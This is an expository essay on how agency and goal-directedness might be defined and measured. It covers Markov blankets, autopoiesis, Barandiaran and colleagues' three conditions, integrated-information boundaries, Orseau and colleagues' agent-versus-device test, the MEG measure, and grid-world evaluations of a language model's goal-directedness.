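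Pearson eventually found that, given a band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as a spot's radius, the spot's core was almost independent of everything beyond the band, with at most 0.005 nats of dependence left. He then repeated the measurement on disks of the same size where there were no spots, and a thinner band was enough. The screening therefore comes from the way chemicals spread over short distances, and the spots differed only in that their influence reached further.

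The experiment also shows that a well-behaved free energy proves little, because the equations that drive the spots contain no beliefs. Pearson wrote a model in which the inside of each spot encodes a belief about its surroundings, and calculated the free energy under that model. It rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards. A simple measure of how far the spot's profile was from average did the same, and the two curves had a correlation of 0.93.

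The test covers one chemical model with one group of settings, and it uses a few averages for each spot, taken at single moments. Different boundary variables, or a record of their history, might better screen off the inside from the outside. But anyone who treats blankets as a mark of agency would still have to find one that works for the spots and not for the empty disks.

### Is a blanket necessary or sufficient?

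The empty disks show that a blanket is not sufficient for agency. More fundamentally, the definition treats the two sides alike. In the three-variable chain, when the blanket is 1, the outside averages 0.9 and the inside is 1 with probability 0.9, so an observer could equally well say that the outside has beliefs about the inside. Swapping the two sides also turns sensory states into active ones. So when a blanket separates a person from a room, we need another criterion to decide which of them is the agent.

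Whether an agent needs a Markov blanket depends on how the blanket is defined. An agent doesn't need a boundary whose present state completely screens off the inside from the outside, because it can remember things that have left no trace at the boundary. Someone who remembers a letter, for example, shares information with its writer that nothing at their skin now records. The more an agent remembers of its surroundings, the less well its boundary's present state screens them off. A requirement about the boundary's history is more plausible, since if the outside can affect the inside by a route that bypasses the boundary, we have probably drawn the boundary in the wrong place. But this condition applies to any properly drawn boundary, including a stone's, so it doesn't distinguish agents from other things.

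In his 2022 "Boundaries" posts, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposed a version that handles memory. He divides the world into a system's interior (its "viscera"), an active boundary, a passive boundary and the environment, and measures leaks in both directions. *Infiltration* is the information that the present environment gives about the next state of the interior and active boundary when the present state of the interior and both boundaries is already known. *Exfiltration* is the corresponding leak from the interior to the environment. Because the calculation takes the present interior as known, a remembered letter does not count as a leak, though a secret that reached someone without passing through their senses would.

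Critch allows these leaks if they are small. Suppose that in the three-variable chain the inside ignores the blanket 5 per cent of the time and copies the outside directly. Once we know the blanket, the outside gives only about 0.0016 bits of further information about the inside, compared with the 0.34 bits they share in total, so the system can still reasonably be said to have a boundary. But Critch requires more than low leakage for a system to count as living. It must also make decisions through its active boundary that help to maintain that boundary. A stone may leak as little as a bacterium, but it isn't living in this sense because it does nothing to hold itself together.

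## Must an agent build and maintain its own boundary?

A living cell must keep making new membrane material, or it will soon lose its membrane. In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela based a theory of life on this fact. They used the term *autopoiesis*, or self-making, for the process by which a system continually produces its own parts, including its boundary. Their successors extended the theory to agency. They argued that a bacterium has goals of its own because it has to keep making itself, and that a thermostat lacks them because it does not have to.

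### A cell that makes its own membrane

The reactions inside a cell produce the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. Neither lasts long without the other. The membrane lets food in and waste out. The cell is autopoietic because its reactions produce the structures that make those same reactions possible, unlike a car factory, which produces cars rather than its own machinery.

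Suppose a cell's membrane has 1,000 units of material. It loses 5 per cent of its material every hour and the reactions inside the cell add 50 units, so it stays at 1,000. If food becomes scarce and the reactions add only 25 units an hour, the membrane shrinks towards 500. If a membrane with fewer than 600 units leaks too badly to hold the chemicals in, the cell dies after 32 hours.

Until then the cell still produces itself but does nothing about the shortage. This is why Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, thought autopoiesis alone could not explain agency. As Tomczyk explains, Di Paolo treats autopoiesis as all or nothing and adds *adaptivity*, which comes in degrees. An adaptive system regulates its activity according to whether its prospects of survival are improving or worsening, and does so before it reaches the limits of survival. A cell that began searching for food when its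 membrane fell below 900 units would start after five hours, with 27 hours left. Ashby's homeostat, by contrast, looks for new settings only after a magnet has moved past its limit, which would be too late if the limit were death.

### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) argues that most definitions of an agent are incomplete because they rely on words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. Russell and Norvig's definition, for instance, does not say what makes something a sensor. Barandiaran et al. start from a description they expect nobody to dispute, that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They derive three conditions from it.

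*Individuality* requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. We can call a desk, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but only our use for them makes them one thing. A bacterium meets the condition because its own processes produce and repair its membrane. A thermostat does not, since a factory assembled it, and whether the heater counts as part of it depends on what we want to explain. Barandiaran and colleagues add that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, each observer would need another observer, without end. But the regress would also end if people had boundaries that nobody drew for them and then drew the thermostat's, so the argument shows only that some agents must have such boundaries.

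*Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be the active source of its interaction with the environment. The active source need not be the side that supplies the energy. Gliding is something a bird does, even though the wind supplies most of the energy, but the cyberneticians went by energy in 1943 and classed a soaring bird as passive. Statistics do not settle which side is active either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it follow almost the same path, and gravity dominates both descents except for a split second at the start.

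Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a capacity to change the conditions of the interaction. They write the state of the system as *S*, the state of the environment as *E*, and the conditions under which they affect each other as *Q*:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*.

The equations for *S* and *E* treat the two sides alike, but the equation for *p* is asymmetric because it lets the system change some of the conditions during an interval *T*. The diver's muscles change the situation from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then produces the motion. A bacterium changes how often it tumbles. A thermostat arguably meets this condition too, because switching the heater on and off changes how the heating affects the room. But if we treat the heater's state as another environmental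 variable, the asymmetry disappears. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often has this choice, and say they would like a more principled criterion.

*Normativity* requires the interaction to succeed or fail by a standard the system itself generates. A bacterium that swims away from sugar fails by such a standard, because it needs the sugar to maintain itself. A planet does not meet this requirement, because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. A thermostat does not meet it either, because if its heater cannot warm a room above 15 degrees, the householder is worse off but the thermostat is not. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's own body, but they are not actions because they serve no norm of the patient's.

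The table gives the verdicts of Barandiaran and colleagues on five cases and applies their conditions to the thermostat.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
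| Thermostat | No | Arguably | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts concern particular interactions. The patient is not the agent of the tremor but is an agent when reaching for a glass.

Barandiaran and colleagues then describe the kind of organisation that would meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The network must also change its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its processes. A candle flame has a very similar network, since its heat melts wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the burning vapour supplies more heat. But the flame does nothing different when the wax runs low, so the definition excludes it for lack of adaptivity.

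If a change counts as adaptive only when it helps to maintain the system, a bacterium that swims towards a poison is not acting as an agent, even though normativity was supposed to allow for failure. We could require only that such changes usually help, but then we have to say in which environments. Tomczyk doubts whether anyone can reliably distinguish an adaptive movement that fails from a dysfunctional one.

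### Minimal autonomy

The philosopher of biology Alvaro Moreno and his co-author Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo proposed in 2000 that the simplest autonomous agents are chemical systems that actively control their own boundary conditions to maintain themselves. In their account, a cell can use reactions that release energy to drive reactions that need it. It also uses this energy to pump ions out through its membrane, against their tendency to flow back in. Without this pumping, dissolved material would build up inside, and water would follow it and could burst the cell.

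The pump thus protects the membrane, and the membrane holds the pump in place and contains the reactions that power it. A system has minimal autonomy when it does work in this way to maintain the structures that allow it to do work. By contrast, the cell does no work to drive water across the same membrane in passive osmosis.

This account gives a tester something definite to look for, but it ties autonomy to metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues drop that restriction. They hold that being alive is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and that the network's processes could also be patterns of brain activity or social habits.

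### Measuring a boundary that moves

The 2009 conditions do not give a numerical measure, which Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia tried to supply in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* (2018). They also objected to identifying the individual first and then asking how it changes its interaction with the environment. When someone uses a tool smoothly, person and tool may work as one device until something interrupts them. They suggest that an agent's causal boundary expands to include parts of the environment when the agent engages with them and shrinks when it disengages.

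They locate the boundary with *integrated information*, written Φ, a measure from a theory of consciousness. To calculate it, they work out how the present state of a group of parts constrains its past and future states. They then cut the group in two where the cut changes these constraints least, and Φ measures the size of that change. If nothing changes, Φ is zero and the group is just a collection of parts. The causal boundary runs around the group with the highest Φ.

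Their model has a sensor, a motor and an environment, each with two possible values. The environment influences the sensor, the sensor influences the motor, and the motor influences the environment. The motor also influences the sensor through a connection of adjustable strength. When this connection was weak, the whole loop had the highest Φ, so nothing separated an agent from its environment. When it was strong, the sensor and motor had the highest Φ by themselves, but the environment barely affected them. Near a strength of 1.1, the highest Φ switched back and forth between the pair and the whole loop.

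Let Δ be the Φ of the sensor and motor minus the Φ of the whole loop. The proposed measure of agency is

*A* = average of |Δ| − |average of Δ|.

If Δ is always 0.1, both terms are 0.1 and *A* is 0. If Δ is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, its average is 0 and *A* is 0.1. The measure is therefore positive only when the boundary moves.

Aguilera and colleagues next gave the system a task. An agent could stand on either of two squares, one lit and one dark, and the light had a 1 in 32 chance of switching squares at each step. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies and alters the more successful candidates, bred agents to spend as much time as possible in the light. The researchers ran it for 5,000 generations at each of 36 strengths of connection between agent and environment, then calculated *A* for the 20 best agents at each strength.

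At most strengths, most of these agents had an *A* of zero. Around a strength of 1, most had a positive *A*, and at higher strengths a minority did. Aguilera and colleagues speculate that near 1 the signal from the environment is strong enough to use but too noisy to rely on alone, so the agent has to combine it with its internal state. With stronger connections, reacting to the signal is enough.

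That explanation is plausible, but *A* does not track how well a system pursues its goal. The agents got better at finding the light as the connections grew stronger, even at strengths where most of them had an *A* of zero. The original three-part loop had a positive *A* near 1.1 although it had no task to fail at. The measure captures a moving boundary, which may accompany interactional asymmetry, but it does not measure normativity.

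### Organisation before statistics

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) return to self-production and try to make it testable. They base agency on *organisational closure*, meaning that a system's processes produce and maintain the constraints that channel those same processes. An enzyme is such a constraint because it speeds up a reaction without being consumed by it. It eventually breaks down, and the cell has to make another. A candle's wick also channels burning, but the flame consumes the wick and never makes a new one.

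Their title refers to the different speeds at which constraints act, decay and return. A snapshot of a cell cannot show closure, because an enzyme may do its work much faster than the cell replaces it. López-Díaz and Gershenson then separate four conditions that other writers often merge:

- *Autonomy* means that the system regenerates its own constraints.
- *Goal-directedness* means that it tends towards states in which it can survive.
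- *Agency* means that it adjusts its dealings with the environment in anticipation of what may happen.
- *Open-endedness* means that it can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success.

A cell that only restores itself after each disturbance is therefore goal-directed but not an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson list the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues among accounts that equate agency with stabilising oneself, and object that flames and thermostats are stable too. This criticism is unfair because the definition already required the norm to come from the system.

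López-Díaz and Gershenson make the contrast with the thermostat more persuasive by putting it in terms of measurement and control. A thermostat measures temperature and controls a heater, but its designer chose what it measures, what it controls and what counts as success. A bacterium's receptors and flagella help to maintain the organisation that produces them. An investigator can test for this by disabling a part and seeing whether the system repairs or replaces it without outside help.

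López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose a *semantic closure index*. The investigator lists the structures that connect signals to actions and weights each by its importance for survival. The index is the share of the total weight that belongs to structures the connection needs and the system maintains itself. If three necessary structures have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the system maintains only the first two, the index is 0.8. A thermostat maintains none of these structures, so it scores 0. A system passes a separate test for anticipation only if its internal states improve predictions of its future survival and disrupting those states makes its actions contribute less to survival.

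López-Díaz and Gershenson give expected scores, not measurements, for several kinds of system. For example, they expect low closure from polymer vesicles, which are tiny synthetic compartments that grow and reproduce without being alive. They would conclude that the measures were too permissive if the vesicles scored as strong agents. This guards against a lax test, but it also means that no score could persuade them that a vesicle was an agent.

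López-Díaz and Gershenson reverse the order of explanation in the work on Markov blankets. They would first establish that a system has organisational closure, and only then use blankets to describe how its parts depend on one another. A cell makes and repairs its membrane, and a blanket in a model of the cell cannot explain why the membrane exists or why its upkeep matters to the cell. Their approach would rule out the empty disks of chemicals that Pearson measured, which had a blanket but nothing that maintained it. We would also know which side of a boundary to examine, since a person maintains their skin and the room does not.

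### Do goals have to come from self-maintenance?

The best argument for the central claim is that a thermostat that lets a room go cold fails only by somebody else's standard, while a bacterium that finds no food dies, regardless of anyone's standard. Jonas based his claim that organisms have purposes of their own on the fact that their survival depends on what they do.

A system can need something to continue existing without pursuing it. A candle flame, for example, needs wax but does not seek it. Adaptivity can account for the pursuit, but it is a form of negative feedback, which a thermostat also has. Self-maintenance must therefore contribute something else, and the obvious candidate is that it determines whose goal the feedback serves. A bacterium's feedback, for example, serves the bacterium itself, whereas a thermostat's serves the householder.

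#### Does the account exclude machines by definition?

A definition modelled on cells does not necessarily exclude machines. Froese and Di Paolo distinguish *behavioural* autonomy, which concerns how a system acts, from *constitutive* autonomy, which concerns whether it produces itself. They concede that their model, built using evolutionary robotics (breeding robot controllers by simulated selection), did not meet all the criteria for constitutive autonomy, but those criteria do not require carbon chemistry. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise say that a non-living system could qualify if it regenerated its own constraints and anticipated threats to its survival.

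The 2009 definition may even include a machine that its proponents would want to exclude, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that drives to its charger when its battery runs low. Driving and charging would each stop without the other, and the robot changes its behaviour in time to keep both going. Read literally, the definition makes it an agent when it recharges. Defenders could reply that the robot makes none of its own parts, but the definition is about processes and deliberately does not require metabolism. Requiring organisational closure would exclude the robot, because it does not replace its wheels and motor when they wear out. It is less clear why building its own wheels would give a robot a goal that it lacked before.

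#### What about goals unrelated to survival?

Writing books, watching films and voting don't directly serve the body's survival, as Tomczyk points out, and a hunger strike works against it. Defenders reply with *sensorimotor autonomy*, the idea that patterns of perception and action can maintain themselves much as a metabolism does. A habit of running every evening persists because each run makes the next more likely, and it fades if the runner neglects it. The habit can therefore have its own norm, which may conflict with the body's, as when someone keeps running on an injured knee.

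This explains habits well but other goals badly. Someone who campaigns to abolish a law hopes to be able to stop campaigning, so success would end the pattern that was supposed to be maintaining itself. A defender could say the campaign sustains some larger identity, but almost any behaviour could be made to fit that description. Nathaniel Barrett identifies a related weakness. When enactivists, as proponents of this approach call themselves, define normativity explicitly, the norm is purely negative. Such a norm can require a system to avoid breaking down, but it gives a novelist no basis for judging which of two endings is better.

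Sensorimotor autonomy also makes it harder to rule out machines as agents. If a pattern of behaviour can generate norms without a metabolism of its own, a robot's behaviour might do so too. Barandiaran and colleagues recommend using robot models to explore this possibility.

#### Can others maintain an agent's boundary?

A running program usually has a clear boundary. The operating system keeps other programs out of the program's memory, and engineers replace failed disks. The program does little of this work itself, so it is not an agent by the individuality condition, even if it plays Go very well.

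Living things also depend on others for their upkeep, however. A kitten needs its mother's warmth, and a patient with kidney failure needs a machine to clean their blood. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that an agent may need other agents to develop and survive. They can add that the patient's body still makes its own cells. But suppose machines gradually took over the rest of the body's maintenance, and the patient still asked for a cup of tea. It would be strange to say that at some point the wish had stopped being the patient's own. A defender of the boundary requirement would have to say that the patient's patterns of thought still maintain themselves, which again bases the argument on something other than a self-made physical boundary.

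#### Extended systems and groups

Tomczyk argues that a system can be an agent without being alive as a whole. When a person solves a problem with a computer, each continually affects what the other does next. Tomczyk holds that the pair sets its own boundary, starts its own activity and pursues something of value, and so meets all three conditions. Groups can meet them too, when their members coordinate so closely that they make sense of a situation together. Tomczyk also reports Fred Cummins's suggestion that if we treat the kitten and its mother as one system, the source of the movement lies inside that system, and the family becomes an agent.

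These cases show that an agent need not be a single organism, but they give little support to the idea that the whole generates its own norms. Tomczyk accepts that an extended system or a group meets the conditions because of its living members. The computer would not deteriorate without this particular user, and the user would survive without the computer, so the pair hardly forms the network of mutual dependence that the 2009 definition requires. If a person's goals were enough to make the whole an agent, a householder and a thermostat would also form one, though it would want the room at 20 degrees only because the householder does.

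## Can observed behaviour show that a system is an agent?

A householder and a thermostat can both keep a room at 20 degrees, but according to accounts based on self-maintenance, only the householder has this goal. Daniel Dennett argues that we may treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires whenever this *intentional stance* helps us predict its behaviour, regardless of where its goals came from. If he is right, a tester can decide whether a system is an agent by finding which kind of description best predicts its behaviour.

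### Why the thermostat sits on the edge

The main alternative is the *physical stance*, which means predicting what a system will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two stances on three of Dennett's examples. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the curve directly. The Go program AlphaGo is the opposite case. Its policy network, which proposes moves, can play at a high level without searching ahead. A physical description of the network would be an enormous list of numbers with no obvious pattern, but "it wants to win" is short and helps an opponent predict much of what it will do.

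Dennett calls the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. It is a borderline case because it can be described by a rule ("if the room is colder than the setting, start heating") or by a goal ("keep the room close to the setting"), and the two descriptions are about equally simple and neither predicts more than the other. Suppose someone also connects the thermostat to the windows, the blinds and a fan. Each addition makes the list of rules longer, since the right use of the blinds depends on the sun and on whether the windows are open, but the description of the goal stays the same. An observer then starts to save some work by predicting the system's behaviour from its goal.

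### Rules against goals

*Agents and Devices* turns this comparison into a calculation. A *device* is a system described directly by its input-output rule, with no mention of a goal. An agent is a system described by a goal, from which the observer works out the actions that would serve it. The tester averages the predictions of many rules, giving each a weight, and does the same with many goals. If both kinds of description start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

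P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>),

where each *M* is the probability that the averaged predictions gave to what the system actually did.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device rule determines the triangle's next move from only its last move and what is directly in front of it: a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. Under the agent description, the triangle knows the map and is heading for one of the balloons, but takes wrong steps at an unknown rate.

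The device description predicts the triangle's moves well when the triangle repeats itself. It starts by giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4, then raises the probability of any move the triangle has already made in the same situation. If the triangle meets one situation six times and always turns left, the probabilities are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7, 5/8 and 6/9, which multiply to 1/84. Guessing would give 1/4,096. The agent description predicts well when the steps lead towards a goal. If the triangle takes the only best step towards a balloon 20 times in a row, averaging over all possible error rates gives 1/21, and allowing for four possible balloons gives at least 1/84. The agent description therefore gives 20 well-aimed steps about the same probability as the device description gives six repetitions.

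Orseau and colleagues report the results as *negative log likelihoods*, which are −ln of the probabilities, so 1/84 becomes 4.43. A lower score means a better prediction. A lead of 1 point makes the odds 2.7 to 1, and a lead of 10 points makes them about 22,000 to 1.

| Run | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 1 in 290 million |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 1 in 110 billion |
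| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The probabilities in the last column follow from the two scores. For circling and wall-following, the gaps reported in the paper are smaller than its scores imply, but the verdicts are the same.

The roundabout route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, yet it is better evidence of agency than the direct one, because the balloon was so hard to reach that even a clumsy route was unlikely to be an accident. Both descriptions did worse than guessing on the random run, where a model that gave every move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.63. The test has no verdict of "neither", so the 92 per cent probability of a device means only that the device description lost less by fitting patterns that weren't there.

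The wall-following triangle also looks like a device partly because the tester listed only the four balloons as possible goals. Orseau and colleagues remark that one could say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that goal was not on the list. Powers's test can also miss a goal that the tester doesn't consider.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to a different one. The device description scored 64.49 and an agent description with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, which makes the odds about a trillion to one in favour of a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. The agent description's score fell to 30.30, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. Allowing the goal to change is reasonable, because people often switch goals halfway. But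 the triangle's movements were the same in both comparisons, so an overwhelming probability can depend on the tester's theory of how agents behave.

A longer list of rules and goals does not remove this dependence. Orseau and colleagues consider including every rule that a computer could follow, with a weight that halves for each extra bit needed to write the rule down. These rules include programs that work out the best way to reach a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds only the length of the planning program to the description. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the evidence for agency can never exceed 1,000 bits, however long the tester watches.

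Penalising slow programs as well as long ones means the device side incurs a large penalty for using the planning program, but the agent side still incurs none for its planning, so nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals, such as counting each bit of the goal twice. That may give sensible answers, but they offer no independent reason for counting each bit twice rather than three times.

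### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do without the list of devices. They compare a goal's predictions with pure chance and ask how much better the goal does. Their measure is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. To calculate it, the tester

1. chooses the decisions to be explained and a possible goal, written as a *utility function* that gives each outcome a number;
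2. finds, for every average utility that a policy could achieve, the most random policy that achieves it;
3. picks whichever of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour;
4. subtracts the score that pure chance would get.

The policies are as random as possible so that the model assumes nothing about the system beyond its level of success. Including every level of success means that a system can be goal-directed without being good at reaching its goal. In symbols,

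MEG = max average of Σ [ln *p*(action) − ln(1 / number of options)],

where *p* is the probability that a policy from step 2 gives to the action, the sum runs over the decisions, and the maximum is over those policies.

Suppose a mouse finds cheese to its left or right equally often and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A policy that chose at random would score ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have the maximum of 0.69, and one that moved at random would have 0.

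A mouse that *avoided* the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also get 0.19, because the measure captures how unlikely the mouse's record with the cheese is to have arisen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions. A mouse that faced ten such choices could score up to 6.93, so a higher score on a longer task doesn't mean that the system pursues its goal more consistently.

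When the tester does not know which goal to try, MacDermott and colleagues search a family of utility functions and keep the highest score. They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which the system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. The system gains 10 points at the goal, loses 10 on each cliff square along the top row, and loses 1 on every other square. Wind sometimes blows the system one square further up than its move would take it.

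One experiment mixed errors into the best policy. As the error rate rose from 0.1 to 0.5, MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2, and MEG for the best-fitting goal fell from 26.1 to 2.9. The low scores for the true reward are surprising, since the policy without errors scored 37.8 in the other experiment. A likely reason is that MEG models a goal-directed system as making serious mistakes less often than harmless ones, whereas these policies were as likely to make errors near the cliff as anywhere else.

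The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and four. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose to 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues explain the overall fall by saying that many policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of trying. They do not explain the rise. MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 35, because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares. A goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better than the reward it had been optimising did.

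MacDermott and colleagues are frank about the limits of the measure:

- The tester must be able to run different policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough.
- The calculation may be impractical in large environments. The search for an unknown goal can also miss the best one, and with a single goal square it found a goal that scored only 34.3, although the true reward scored 37.8.
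- The result depends on which variables the goal may refer to. Any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. If the tester overlooks the variable that the system cares about, the score may be far too low.
- The score describes behaviour only in the situations that the system meets. Two robots might have the same policy except at the front door, where one turns left and the other right. They could spend the rest of the day in different rooms and get very different scores.

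### A goal for every behaviour

Any test that requires only that *some* goal fit a system's behaviour has a problem, because the goal of doing exactly what it does fits every system. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine an observer who knows a system's entire policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. The observer can attribute to the system any imagined environment and success signal for which its policy gives the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs and need not resemble the real one.

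The companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that every system can be interpreted as an agent whose policy is the best way to pursue some goal, given its beliefs. If the policy isn't random, there is even an interpretation in which no other policy would do as well, because the system believes that any other action would end all chance of success. For example, a stone can be interpreted as lying still because it believes that moving would make its goal impossible. A random policy is never the only best choice, because if tossing a coin between left and right is optimal, always going left is just as good. The paper questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

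McGregor and colleagues present their result as a challenge to *Agents and Devices*, but that test requires more than the existence of a goal that fits the behaviour. The goals on its list, weighted in advance, must predict the behaviour better than the rules do. A goal that spells out every movement of the stone is as long as the list of movements, so a tester who penalises long descriptions gains nothing from it. MacDermott and colleagues exclude such goals by letting utility depend on where the system ends up and not on what it does. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework cannot yet determine which interpretations are better, and that nobody is likely to find the trivial ones useful. Their result is still important because it shows that "behaves as if it had a goal" excludes stones only if the possible goals are restricted.

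Even among sensible goals, too many fit the same behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask what the mouse in the maze wants. It might want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat it now or to store it, or just to stop being hungry. On an ordinary day, the mouse would take the same route with any of these goals. The tester can distinguish some of them by swapping the cheese for another food or feeding the mouse beforehand, but each remaining goal can be divided into more specific ones.

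MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that makes this difficulty precise. If a mouse's choices affect whether it gets the cheese only by affecting whether it goes through a door, the mouse must score at least as high for going through the door as for getting the cheese. A tester can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting for the final outcome, but cannot tell from the score whether the door is a means or an end.

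### Ability, belief and desire

A system can also fail to reach a goal for reasons unrelated to what it wants. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none. MEG gives the mouse a score of 0 for cheese, because nothing it does affects whether it gets any. This is a problem because the mouse gets 0 however hard it searches, much as Scheffler's cat gets no closer to a mouse that isn't there. Rajcic and Søgaard mistakenly argue that the example shows MEG is too permissive, because the mouse's search would be indistinguishable from random wandering.

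They also imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one walks away, the other mouse and any observer have to work out whether the first has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing. A model in which each mouse reasons about the other can account for a bluff, but the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

Beliefs cause a similar problem, as in this example adapted from McGregor and colleagues. A messenger wants at least one of two messages to get through and never hears whether either did. The first gets through 90 per cent of the time. When it does, only the north road will be open for the second message, and when it doesn't, only the south road will be. The messenger should send the second message south, because it is needed only if the first one failed. An observer who saw the messenger choose a road that is closed nine times out of ten might wrongly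 conclude that the messenger was misinformed or didn't care whether the messages arrived.

Limited memory can even make random behaviour the best available. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can never remember having passed the first. The driver will fail by always turning off or by never turning off. Turning off with probability one half succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best possible without memory. This driver would look aimless to a tester who assumed that agents remember where they have been.

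One way to distinguish a system's goal-directedness from its ability is to measure the ability first. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates what a model can do in controlled settings, then calculates the best performance possible with those abilities. Suppose a model can do each of three steps correctly 90 per cent of the time. It should then complete a task that needs all three about 73 per cent of the time. If it succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, lack of skill at the individual steps doesn't explain the difference, though the model may still be bad at combining them.

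Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, could find its way across a grid to a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. It made more mistakes when grids were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

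They then added a key. When the key opened a door blocking the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On a grid with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent on the same grid without the key.

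An observer could say that the model wanted the key a little, or that it wanted only the goal and wrongly believed that the key would help. These runs are consistent with both explanations. Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained *probes*, small programs that try to recover specific information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. A move that looks like a mistake on the real grid may be sensible on the model's own map, which an observer could not learn from the moves alone.

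### Reading goal-directedness from a network

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness itself instead of a map. They begin with three ways of producing a policy. One picks actions at random. Another picks a reward for every state or transition at random and finds a policy that is nearly optimal for those rewards. The last does the same but makes almost all the rewards zero, so that a good policy has to look further ahead. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio

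*G* = P(policy | more goal-directed method) / P(policy | less goal-directed method).

Nobody can calculate this ratio directly for a large system, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of policies from each method and gives a policy a probability *p* of coming from the more goal-directed one, then *G* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.8 gives a *G* of 4.

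In small environments with ten states, the most useful clue for telling optimised policies from random ones was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, which random policies did more often. That clue seems to have misled the classifiers in a larger test, a game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as before. Swapping every action for another also made no difference, as long as the taxi still stayed put wherever it had before. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably responding to how often the taxi stayed where it was.

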